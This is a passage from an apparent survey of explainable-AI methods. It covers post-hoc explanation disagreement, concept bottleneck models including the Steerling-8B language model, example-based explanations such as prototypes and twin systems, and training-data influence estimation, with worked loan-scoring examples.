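Post-hoc explanations can also conflict when there is only one model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Krishna and colleagues and by Bordt and colleagues showing that different methods tend to give widely different results, which is known as the disagreement problem. Some disagreements are harmless. LIME and SHAP gave income opposite signs for the bank's applicant because they measure different things, and anyone could see this from the formula. An opaque model has no readable formula to check. Developers can also exploit the problem, as Sharma and colleagues showed how to build a model whose explanations always look harmless.

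Günther and colleagues argue that better explanation methods would not be enough, because a local explanation reveals too little about a complicated function. They imagine a recipient who knows only that the model f belongs to some class of functions F, such as all decision trees. After seeing the prediction for a query, the recipient can narrow F down to

F_predict = the functions in F that give the same prediction for the query.

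After seeing the explanation, the recipient can narrow it down further to

F_explain = the functions in F_predict that also have the same explanation.

Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it restricts what the model might predict on other inputs. More precisely, there must be a positive probability that, on a random sample of inputs, the functions in F_explain can produce fewer patterns of predictions than those in F_predict.

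They prove that the gradient is not informative if F contains all differentiable functions (those with a well-defined slope everywhere), because the slope at one point doesn't limit how sharply a function can bend just beyond it. SHAP scores are also uninformative if F contains decision trees of any depth. Both become informative if F is simple enough, for example if the functions have limited slopes and curvature or the trees are shallow.

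An extra guarantee about the model can therefore make an explanation useful. Suppose that the bank's model is opaque and that the applicant's score of −1 rises by 0.1 for each extra thousand pounds of income. On its own, this doesn't show what would happen if the applicant earned 20 thousand more. But if the bank can guarantee that the slope changes by at most 0.002 per thousand pounds, the new score must be

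−1 + 0.1 × 20 ± ½ × 0.002 × 20² = 1 ± 0.4,

which is enough for approval.

The result applies to tabular data and to recipients who know only the model's class. It also defines information strictly, whereas an applicant may only want to know what affected their own score. It does not show that a model must be readable before post-hoc explanations can be useful, because a network with millions of parameters could satisfy a limit on its curvature and still be impossible to read.

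### Cases on the boundary

A decision tree that is too large to grasp as a whole can still give short explanations. In a balanced tree with 4,096 end points, each prediction needs only 12 yes-or-no tests. Rudin describes a similar case in which a lender refuses a loan if an applicant meets any one of hundreds of conditions, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of missed payments. The lender only has to show the applicant the condition they met, which is a short and exact explanation even though the complete model would fill several pages. Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature, since a huge tree or linear model can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

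Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, turns a linear score s into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

If the bank's score worked this way, its coefficient of 0.1 for income would mean that each extra thousand pounds multiplied the odds of approval, p / (1 − p), by e⁰·¹, or about 1.11. Few people think in odds, so analysts often calculate the marginal effect, which is the slope of the probability itself:

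0.1 × p × (1 − p).

The marginal effect of income is about 2 percentage points per thousand pounds at a score of −1, but less than half a point at a score of 3. *Methods Overview* counts marginal effects as post-hoc because an analyst calculates them after training and can do the same for other models, but here they follow exactly from the formula. Similarly, an analyst can get the applicant's SHAP score for income directly from the model or by a post-hoc method, since it is the coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's income and the average, 0.1 × (30 − 35) = −0.5.

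Many neural networks combine information from different parts of an input as a weighted sum. These attention weights are a real part of the calculation, but a large weight doesn't imply a large effect. If two words have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 0.1 and 2, they contribute 0.08 and 0.4 to the sum, so the word with the smaller weight contributes five times as much. Rudin shows attention maps for a photograph of a dog in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the evidence for "transverse flute". *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) distinguishes identifying which attributes a model used from explaining how it used them, and attention weights can at best identify the attributes.

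In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a neural network first predicts concepts that people have named, and a simpler model then uses only these concepts to make the final prediction. For example, a bird classifier might predict "yellow beak" and "striped wings" and then add up their weighted scores for each species. The second step is easy to follow, but the neural network that predicts the concepts is still opaque.

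A concept's score can also carry information that isn't part of the concept's name, a problem known as leakage. For example, the bird classifier might learn to score yellow beaks 0.90 in photographs of forests and 0.95 in photographs of lakes. The second step could then use the difference to recognize water birds, even though only the beak appears in the explanation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that such an explanation can be correct about the numbers but wrong about their meaning. It would still predict exactly what happens if someone changes the "yellow beak" score.

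### An interpretable language model

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs apply the bottleneck idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it to fill in hidden tokens (words or pieces of words), using 1.35 trillion tokens of text. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens.

The training text needed concept labels, so the team first had a language model tag 44 million short passages. They grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts and trained a smaller model to label the rest of the text. Steerling-8B also has about three times as many unnamed concepts, which it learns without labels. Just before the output, a concept module splits the network's internal representation into three parts:

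representation = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual.

The residual is whatever the concepts fail to capture. Each concept has its own vector, or list of numbers, and an activation between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly it is present. The last layer is linear, so the score of each possible next token splits into the same three parts without any approximation. A single concept contributes

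activation × (concept vector · token vector),

where the dot product in brackets measures how well the two vectors align. If "Mediterranean cuisine" contributes 1.5 to the score for "olive", setting its activation to zero lowers that score by exactly 1.5. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each prediction.

The table compares Steerling-8B's benchmark scores, in percent, with those of ordinary open models of similar size. Scores for the base versions are averages over seven benchmarks. Scores for the instruction-tuned versions, which have extra training in following requests, are averages over six different ones.

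| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues emphasize that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power as Steerling-8B, and that its base version comes within about 10% of their average. The instruction-tuned version is about 26% below the average of its rivals. Because the models differ in data and computing power, these scores can't show how much the concept module lowers performance. More direct evidence comes from smaller models that Madsen and colleagues trained with and without the module. In these, the module caused a small, fixed change in how quickly performance improved with computing power. These experiments are also hard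 to interpret, because the module accounts for about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling-8B.

The architecture guarantees the arithmetic of the concept scores, but not that people can understand them. On average, concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the three parts in the base version. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction people can put into words. The names are also only approximately right. Another language model rated how well each name fits the tokens its concept promotes, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels early in training, then phased this out so that the model would learn to work without labels. None of their four measures of interpretability tests for leakage directly.

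The guarantee covers only the final step. Most of the network, which calculates the activations, is as opaque as in any other language model. When Madsen and colleagues added concept vectors at earlier layers of a version not specially trained for this, many of the rarer concepts never became active. Steerling-8B's other explanations are closer to post-hoc methods. It scores the input tokens using integrated gradients, with a hidden token as the neutral starting point. This is a better starting point than usual because the model has learned to treat hidden tokens as missing information. It finds related training text by searching for similar passages using representations from a different model, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that these passages caused the output.

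### Kind, degree or source of evidence

Leonelli argues that post-hoc explanation differs in kind, not degree, from reasoning that people can inspect from the start. He proposes a system for decisions such as eligibility for benefits. A language model would read an applicant's documents and fill in variables such as income and employment, and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, would calculate the result. An applicant could then challenge a particular link in the diagram. But if the language model misread the income, the diagram would show the calculation from the wrong number without explaining the mistake. Leonelli describes the translation from text to variables as unsolved. His system, like Steerling-8B, is partly readable and partly opaque, so his distinction cannot sort whole systems into two kinds.

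A single scale from opaque to transparent doesn't work well for classifying explanations. A decision tree with 4,096 leaves gives exact explanations but is unreadable as a whole, while a LIME chart is easy to read but may be inaccurate. Sheh and Monteath instead classify explanations by their source, ranging from those that come from the process that made the decision to those that an outside observer could have produced. They add that a printout of every weight in a neural network comes from the decision process but is useless to people.

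Intrinsic and post-hoc explanations are best distinguished by the source of their evidence, provided that each claim is considered separately. For Steerling-8B, a concept's contribution comes directly from the calculation, the meaning of its name comes from tests of the trained model, and the related passages come from a search outside the model. A single label for the system would hide these differences, but Zhong's framework can represent them because it records a source for every claim.

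## Similar cases and prototypes

The related passages that Steerling-8B retrieves are an example-based explanation, which consists of one or more data points. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, also count parts of data points, such as a patch of a photograph. They distinguish natural examples, which come from the training data, from generated examples, which an algorithm makes. They prefer natural examples because these are realistic by definition, whereas a generated image may resemble nothing in the real data. However, the training data may not contain a good example for a given query.

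Researchers define this family of explanations differently. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, group similar, typical and counterfactual examples together. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, aim more narrowly to establish causal links between the training data and the model's behaviour. A past case can resemble the query without having noticeably affected the model, so it might not qualify under the narrower view. The wider definition is better for classification because it depends only on what the recipient sees.

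### Case-based reasoning

Explaining by example has its roots in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting the solutions to old ones. In 1994, Aamodt and Plaza described it as a four-step cycle in which the system retrieves the most similar past case, reuses its solution, revises the solution if it doesn't fit, and retains the new case for the future. An estate agent does much the same when valuing a house by the prices of similar houses nearby. The retrieved case is the basis of the answer, so it can also serve as the explanation.

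Most systems retrieve cases with the k-nearest neighbours method (k-NN):

1. Write the query and every past case as lists of numbers.
2. Choose a measure of distance, such as the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences.
3. Calculate the distance from the query to each past case.
4. Return the k cases with the smallest distances.

The refused loan applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 10, written (30, 10). Two past applicants are (29, 9) and (36, 7). Their distances from the query are √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 and √(6² + 3²) ≈ 6.7, so k-NN returns (29, 9) first. The model gives that past applicant a score of −0.9 and refuses the loan. The refused applicant can see that the model treats a nearly identical person the same way, which is some evidence of consistency. However, the case doesn't show whether income or debt was the problem, or how far the applicant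 is from approval.

The second person, (36, 7), scores 0.2 and gets the loan. This case is more useful to someone who wants a different result, and such a case can serve as a counterfactual explanation. It shows that earning 6 thousand more and owing 3 thousand less would be enough. The applicant needs both changes, since either one alone gives a score of −0.4, but the example doesn't show this.

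Retrieved cases should appear with the model's predictions rather than their real outcomes, because showing the real outcomes helped to hide discrimination in Correll and colleagues' bar exam experiment.

### Bringing the model into the distance

The distances above don't depend on the bank's formula. If the bank switched to a model that ignored debt, (29, 9) would still be nearer to the query than (36, 7). Distance between inputs therefore describes the data, and the only information about the model is its prediction for each retrieved case.

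*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tests whether similarity measures take the model into account, using a check that other researchers had developed for saliency maps. It ranks the training cases by similarity to a query, first with a trained model and then with the same kind of model given random parameters. If a measure takes the model into account, the two rankings should be nearly unrelated. For distance between inputs, they are identical because that distance doesn't depend on the model.

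As a remedy, Caruana and colleagues suggested in 1999 measuring distance in the network's last hidden layer, the internal representation just before the output. This measure passed the test, but one combining all the hidden layers did not pass reliably, because on some datasets the two rankings had a correlation above 0.7.

Hanawa and colleagues also tested whether the examples would make sense to people. The first test checks whether the nearest training case belongs to the class the model predicted for the query, since a picture of a dog would be an odd justification for the label "cat". For the second, they randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained a model on these, and checked whether the nearest case came from the same original class as the query. A picture of a frog would be a poor explanation for a cat's label, even if both animals belonged to the same merged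 class. The table gives average success rates in percent for four of the 14 measures, across image, text and tabular datasets.

| Measure | Depends on the model | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | no | 61.5 | 64.4 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | yes | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Cosine similarity across all hidden layers | not reliably | 87.1 | 73.8 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | yes | 99.6 | 75.3 |

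The gradient in the last row is the direction in which training on a case would push the model's parameters. Two cases are similar by this measure if they would push the parameters in nearly the same direction. Hanawa and colleagues recommend this measure, but its score for class is near-perfect partly because the gradient depends on the case's label. Its lead is much smaller in the last column. There, the last hidden layer does no better than the raw inputs, probably because training a network to separate two large classes does little to preserve the differences within them.

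These are minimum requirements, so a measure can pass them and still reflect the model badly. A measure that fails the first test can't show how the model represents a query.

### Twin systems

A twin system pairs an opaque neural network with a case-based system that works from the same data. The network makes a prediction, and the case-based system uses information about what the network has learned to retrieve similar cases as an explanation. Keane and Kenny (2019) coined the term in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* after checking 1,102 search results. They found 34 papers describing 21 such systems, the earliest from 1999. They regard the retrieved cases as justifying the network's output, not as showing how the network reached it.

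The early twins gave each feature a single weight for all queries. For instance, Shin and colleagues set a feature to zero in every training case and averaged the resulting changes in the network's output. Features that changed the output more counted for more in the distance calculation. A single weight works poorly if a feature matters in only some regions of the data.

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, proposed comparing contributions instead of features. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its value multiplied by its coefficient, which gives the refused applicant 3 for income and −2 for debt. Consider two more past applicants:

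| Past applicant | Distance between inputs | Contributions | Distance between contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 13) | 3 | (3, −2.6) | 0.6 |
| (34, 10) | 4 | (3.4, −2) | 0.4 |

The first is closer to the query in raw numbers, but the second is closer in contributions, because the model gives debt twice the weight of income. Contributions also don't depend on the choice of units. If the bank recorded debt in pounds and left income in thousands, debt would dominate the distance between inputs, but the contributions would stay the same.

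A neural network has no fixed coefficients, so Kenny and Keane estimate the contributions with feature attribution methods such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They call this approach COLE (Contributions Oriented Local Explanations). To test it, they let the retrieved cases vote on a prediction and measured how often the vote matched the network's output. On seven tabular datasets, agreement averaged 91.1% for ordinary k-NN and 99.0% for COLE with DeepLIFT. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they compared cases by 1,000 features from inside an image network. Agreement was 78.3% with the features' raw activations and 99.99% with their contributions. Calculating the contributions for all 60,000 photographs took under two hours on a laptop, and each later search took less than a twentieth of a second.

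The retrieved cases can make an error easier to understand. When a network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0, the three nearest cases were zeros that looked rather like sixes.

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) overstate the case in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* when they take the high agreement between the twin and the network as credible evidence that the twin has captured the network's decision process. Kenny and Keane removed the training cases that the network misclassified, and agreement was lower when they left them in. With more than two classes, COLE also calculates each case's contributions to the class the network predicts for it, which makes neighbours more likely to share a prediction. Two systems can also agree on nearly every output but use different reasons, as Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail rules showed. COLE's cases are at most as faithful as the attribution scores behind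 them, and Poché and colleagues point out that researchers have questioned whether such scores capture a network's internal process.

### Prototypes and criticisms

Similar cases explain one prediction at a time, while prototypes give an overview of a whole dataset or class through a small set of representative examples. Prototypes alone can oversimplify the data, so *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) adds criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. The paper's algorithm, MMD-critic, finds both prototypes and criticisms.

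MMD-critic needs a kernel, a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is

k(a, b) = exp(−γ × squared distance between a and b),

which is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as they move apart. The number γ sets how quickly it falls. The algorithm uses the kernel to calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how different two distributions are. For m prototypes z and n data points x, its square is

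MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(zᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where each sum runs over all pairs. In words, this is the average similarity among the prototypes, minus twice the average similarity between prototypes and data, plus the average similarity within the data. The first term discourages prototypes that duplicate one another, and the second favours prototypes from crowded regions. The third is the same for any choice of prototypes. MMD-critic adds prototypes one at a time, each time taking the case that reduces the total most.

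It then looks for criticisms with the witness function,

witness(x) = average similarity of x to the data − average similarity of x to the prototypes.

A value far from zero means that the prototypes misrepresent how common cases like x are. The algorithm chooses such cases as criticisms and adjusts the selection to keep them different from one another.

Suppose that the bank has 20 past applicants, of whom nine are renters, nine are homeowners and two are self-employed. To keep the sums easy, let the similarity be 1 within a group and 0 between groups. With one renter and one homeowner as prototypes,

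MMD² = 0.5 − 2 × 0.45 + 0.415 = 0.015.

The witness function is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05 for renters and homeowners, and 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 for the self-employed, so the self-employed are the best candidates for criticisms. Making one of them a third prototype would raise MMD² to about 0.08, because the self-employed would then be a third of the prototypes but only a tenth of the applicants.

*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) avoids this problem by giving each prototype a weight. With weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the three prototypes match the data exactly and MMD² is 0. It can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another, such as the past applicants who best represent this year's.

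The results depend on choices that the data don't determine. The self-employed applicants are criticisms if the analyst asks for two prototypes, but one of them could be a prototype in a larger set. The Alan Turing Institute's *Prototype and Criticism Models* warns that the selection also depends heavily on the similarity measure.

### Do prototypes explain a model?

The calculation for the 20 applicants didn't use a model. Two banks with the same past applicants and opposite lending rules would get the same prototypes and criticisms. By themselves, these examples explain a dataset, which was the stated purpose of MMD-critic. In their slides, Kim and colleagues leave model-dependent kernels to future work.

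An analyst can run the model on the chosen cases afterwards. If it rejects both self-employed applicants although they repaid their loans, the bank has found a likely weakness by checking a handful of cases. The model's predictions are the evidence of the weakness, and the prototypes and criticisms only help the analyst decide which cases to check.

The other option is to let the model affect the selection. *MMDCritic*, from the documentation of DEEL's explanation library, describes how to run the algorithm on a network's internal representations instead of raw inputs. Two images then count as similar if the network represents them similarly, so the prototypes show how the network organizes the data. They still don't show which features of an image affected the network's prediction. *Understanding the Extra Ordinary* (Dreyer, 2024) gets closer to this by comparing predictions based on how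 relevant each concept was to them. The prototypes then represent the typical ways a network recognizes a class, and a prediction unlike any of them may indicate faulty data or a spurious shortcut. Relevance scores gave better prototypes than activations did, which is consistent with Kenny and Keane's results for similar cases.

### Models that predict from examples

Examples can also be part of the model. The simplest such model stores a few prototypes and gives each query the class of the nearest one. ProtoSelect, a method from 2011, chooses these prototypes by drawing a ball of fixed radius around each candidate. It aims for a small set of balls that leaves few cases uncovered and covers few cases of the wrong class.

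If such a model used (29, 9) as the prototype for refusal and (36, 7) as the prototype for approval, it would refuse the applicant at (30, 10), and the complete reason would be that the refusal prototype is nearer. This explanation is intrinsic to the prototype model, which is different from the bank's. At a debt of 10, the prototype model approves anyone with an income above about 33.1, while the bank's formula requires 40, so using the two prototypes to explain the formula would give the applicant bad advice.

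*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) combines this approach with a neural network. The network turns each case into an internal representation, and k-NN makes the prediction from the nearest training cases. The prediction is a weighted sum of those cases' labels. If five neighbours have equal weight and four of them are refusals, the predicted probability of approval is 0.2. Dong and colleagues found that a few training cases could account for a prediction without any loss of accuracy compared with the original network, but that accuracy could depend heavily on the layer used for the representation. In a twin system, by contrast, deleting the retrieved cases from the explanation system would not change the network's prediction.

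### Prototype networks

ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced, compares parts of images instead of whole ones. It classifies a photograph of a bird in three steps:

1. A neural network divides the photograph into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
2. The model compares every patch with each of its prototypes, which are lists of the same length, and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype.
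3. It multiplies these similarities by learned weights that connect the prototypes to the classes, and adds up the results for each class.

The score for a class is therefore

class score = Σ (weight of prototype × highest similarity to any patch).

Suppose two prototypes for the cardinal show a crest and a red beak, with weights of 2 and 1. If the best matches in the photograph have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, they contribute 1.8 and 0.5 to the score for "cardinal". The explanation is the matching pairs of patches and these numbers.

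During training, the prototypes start as lists of numbers that don't correspond to any picture. ProtoPNet periodically replaces each one with the representation of a patch from a training image, so a person can see the patch whose representation the model uses in its comparisons. An earlier network by Li and colleagues needed a decoder to turn its prototypes into pictures, which worked for handwritten digits but reportedly not for more complex images. The later ProtoTree arranges the prototypes in a decision tree, where the image's similarity to the prototype at each split determines which branch it follows.

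Kenny and Keane objected in 2019 that prototype networks were hard to train and less accurate than ordinary ones, although Rudin considered the loss of accuracy small. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of papers from 2019 to 2024, found that the main concern was the quality and number of the prototypes. It also found that researchers have no standard way to evaluate these networks, which makes it hard to tell whether newer designs are better.

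### When people and networks see different similarities

A pair of matching patches shows that the network rated them as similar, but not why. A person who sees two red, round objects may assume that colour matters when the network is responding to shape. Nauta and colleagues therefore add a post-hoc test to a model that was meant to be interpretable without one. They alter one property of an image at a time, such as hue or shape, and measure how much the similarity score changes. If changing the hue of the cardinal's crest left the score at 0.9, colour would not be the reason for the match.

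The mismatch can be worse than confusing colour with shape. In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that barely visible changes to a photograph, including specially designed noise and the traces of JPEG compression, could cause ProtoPNet to make comparisons that make no sense to a person. The network calculates similarity between internal representations, and its design does not guarantee that patches with similar representations look alike.

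Some newer methods make the basis of the comparison more explicit. LucidPPN, a prototype network from 2024, processes colour separately from a greyscale version of the image, so a person can see how much each contributes to a match. *This part looks alike this* (2025) identifies the important features of a query and its prototype in tabular data, where the two may share dozens of features that don't matter. These methods narrow what "similar" means, but they don't make the network's representations readable. For example, a greyscale match could still depend on texture when a person sees a similarity in shape.

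Explanation by example can be intrinsic, as in prototype networks, although Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list it as post-hoc. In ProtoPNet, the contribution of 1.8 from the crest is an exact part of the calculation, but the claim that the network matched the two patches because both show a crest is an interpretation and needs separate evidence.

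## Influential training examples

An influential example is a training example whose removal or reweighting would noticeably change the model or one of its predictions. Similar cases and prototypes need not have affected the model. Suppose the bank deletes one past applicant's record and retrains the loan model. If the refused applicant's score rises from −1 to 0.1, the deleted record was influential, even if the two people had nothing in common. Poché and colleagues point out that influential examples can give either local or global explanations.

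Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how far influence and similarity can differ. They trained two classifiers on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, then chose as the query a picture of a fish that both classified correctly. The first classifier compared pixels, and its influential photographs were close to the query by that measure. Photographs of fish mostly helped the prediction, while those of dogs mostly hurt it. The second classifier was a neural network, and some of its most helpful photographs were of dogs. A photograph of a dog can help the network classify a fish because training on a contrasting example may also reduce the error on the query.

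### Estimating influence without retraining

The direct way to measure a training example's influence is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training the model again and comparing the results. Doing this for each of 50,000 examples takes 50,000 training runs. To avoid the retraining, Koh and Liang adapted influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates the result from the trained model.

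The estimate uses the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on one example. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes.

1. At the lowest average loss, the gradients of all the training examples cancel out, so their average is zero.
2. Give one example a little extra weight, ε. The gradients no longer cancel, and the remainder is ε × the example's gradient.
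3. The parameters have to move until the total is zero again. The distance depends on the curvature of the average loss, written H (the Hessian, a table of second derivatives). Moving the parameters by Δ changes the average gradient by about H × Δ, so Δ ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ × the example's gradient.
4. Each of n examples has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n.

The result is

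change in parameters ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × gradient of the removed example.

Multiplying the estimated parameter change from removing a training example by the gradient of the query's loss gives the estimated change in that loss. The example was helpful for the query if removing it would raise the loss, and harmful if removing it would lower the loss.

H is the difficult part because it has an entry for every pair of parameters, which means a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Koh and Liang avoid building H by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and the query's gradient. They calculate this product once and reuse it for every training example.

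### A worked case

Consider a model that always predicts the same number. Someone fits it to the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimizing the squared error, so it predicts their average, 4. At this prediction, the gradient for the value 10 is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12, and the curvature is 2. The estimated effect of removing the 10 is

¼ × (−12) ÷ 2 = −1.5,

which would lower the prediction to 2.5. But the average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true shift is −2.

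| Value removed | Estimated shift | True shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.67 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 10 | −1.5 | −2 |

The value closest to the prediction, 3, has the least influence. The estimates rank the four values correctly, but each is three quarters of the true shift. They extend the effect of a tiny change in weight in a straight line to complete removal. Removing the 10 also lowers the curvature by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5, and −3 ÷ 1.5 gives the correct shift of −2. In this model the estimate is always (n − 1)/n of the true shift, so with 1,000 values the error would be 0.1%.

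Influence estimates can be very useful for simple models with plenty of data. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They had deliberately removed most of the children from the data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made many errors on other children. The coefficients didn't reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But for a child the model got wrong, each of the four children in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

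### Why deep networks are harder

The squared error in the worked case has a single lowest point, and training reaches it. A deep network's loss has many low points, and the one training reaches depends on the starting parameters and the order of the data. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss settles. H may then have no usable inverse, so researchers add a damping constant to it, which also keeps the estimated parameters near their current values.

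*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divided the resulting error into five parts. Three accounted for most of it: the estimate starts from the trained network instead of from scratch, damping keeps the parameters close to their trained values, and retraining a network that hasn't converged changes it even when no examples are removed. The straight-line approximation, which caused all the error in the worked case, mattered much less, as did the approximate inversion of H.

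They also compared the estimates with three ways of measuring the effect of removing an example. The first retrains the network from scratch, and the second continues training from the existing parameters. The third, the proximal Bregman response function, removes the example's effect while penalizing changes to the network's parameters and its other predictions. The table gives the correlations for networks that classify handwritten digits, where 1 is perfect agreement.

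| Network | Retrained from scratch | Continued training | Constrained removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Koh and Liang had found a correlation of 0.86 in a neural network, but under easier conditions. Their network had only 2,616 parameters, they continued training from its existing parameters, and they tested the 100 most influential examples. Bae and colleagues instead removed 20 examples at random, most of which probably had tiny effects.

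Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are accurate, but for a different question from the one people usually have in mind. This defends the calculation well, and constrained removal may be enough for finding faulty data. But their conclusion doesn't justify telling the refused applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if a certain record had never existed, because that is a claim about retraining.

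### Other ways to trace a prediction to data

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follow the training process instead of imagining a removal. Their method, TracIn, credits an example with the fall in the query's loss at each training step that uses it. For a small step, this is approximately

step size × (gradient of the example · gradient of the query).

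Recording every step is impractical, so the usual version adds up this product over a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. It needs no inverse of H. It also handles duplicates better. If the bank's data contain the same record twice, deleting one copy may change nothing, even though the two together had a large effect.

In a test on small photographs, Garima and colleagues gave 10% of the training images wrong labels and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer. The choice of checkpoints matters because gradients shrink late in training. Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than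 the final checkpoint did. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that people often use only the final checkpoint. With a single checkpoint and gradients scaled to equal length, TracIn becomes the gradient similarity that Hanawa and colleagues recommended for retrieving similar cases, so influence and similarity are not always separate methods.

A more expensive approach is to learn the effects of removal from many actual retrainings. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. For each query they then fitted a linear model,

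predicted output = constant + sum of the weights of the examples in the subset,

where the output is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. The predictions correlated above 0.99 with the average output of networks trained on new random halves. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so the full set would keep eight processors busy for about a week. For larger models, this many runs would be out of the question.

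The fitted weights showed that many predictions depend on a small number of training images. For half of the test photographs, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images (0.4% of the data) was enough to make the networks wrong. However, a datamodel describes what the training procedure does on average, so it doesn't explain why one particular network made its prediction.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) measure influence on a single network. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, then calculate exactly how the query's loss depends on each example's weight by applying the chain rule through every step of training. To test the method, they removed random sets of 1% of the data, retrained, and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10, where earlier methods reached 0.25. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model trained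 on instructions and responses, where earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in weight, which many standard procedures don't. It also needs a separate pass through training for each query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce this computation by handling many queries together.

### Tracing language models

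Researchers have applied estimates that need less computation to much larger models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) covers models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes a system that scored all 365 million passages in the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters, without first narrowing them down by keyword search.

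The scores are harder to check than to produce. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies two kinds of test, one that retrains models on random subsets of the data and one that checks whether a method ranks known supporting passages first. Retraining a 52-billion-parameter model for every test is impractical, so the 2023 paper checked its estimates against constrained removal. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that when researchers changed language models' training data, influence estimates sometimes corresponded only weakly to the effects.

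Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, combined both kinds of test on small models, the largest trained on 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every training sentence they could find with a certain property, such as reflexive pronouns or a particular fact, and trained a second model on the rest. They took queries that only the original model got right and checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. For each query, they compared influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", with influence on an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself".

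Of the ten sentences the best method ranked highest, up to 86% had the target property for phrases like "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives. BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by shared words, reached 100% for reflexives. For facts, the best figures were 35% with one training set and 26% with Wikipedia.

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which ranked high partly because scaling all gradients to the same length gives each word in a short text more weight.

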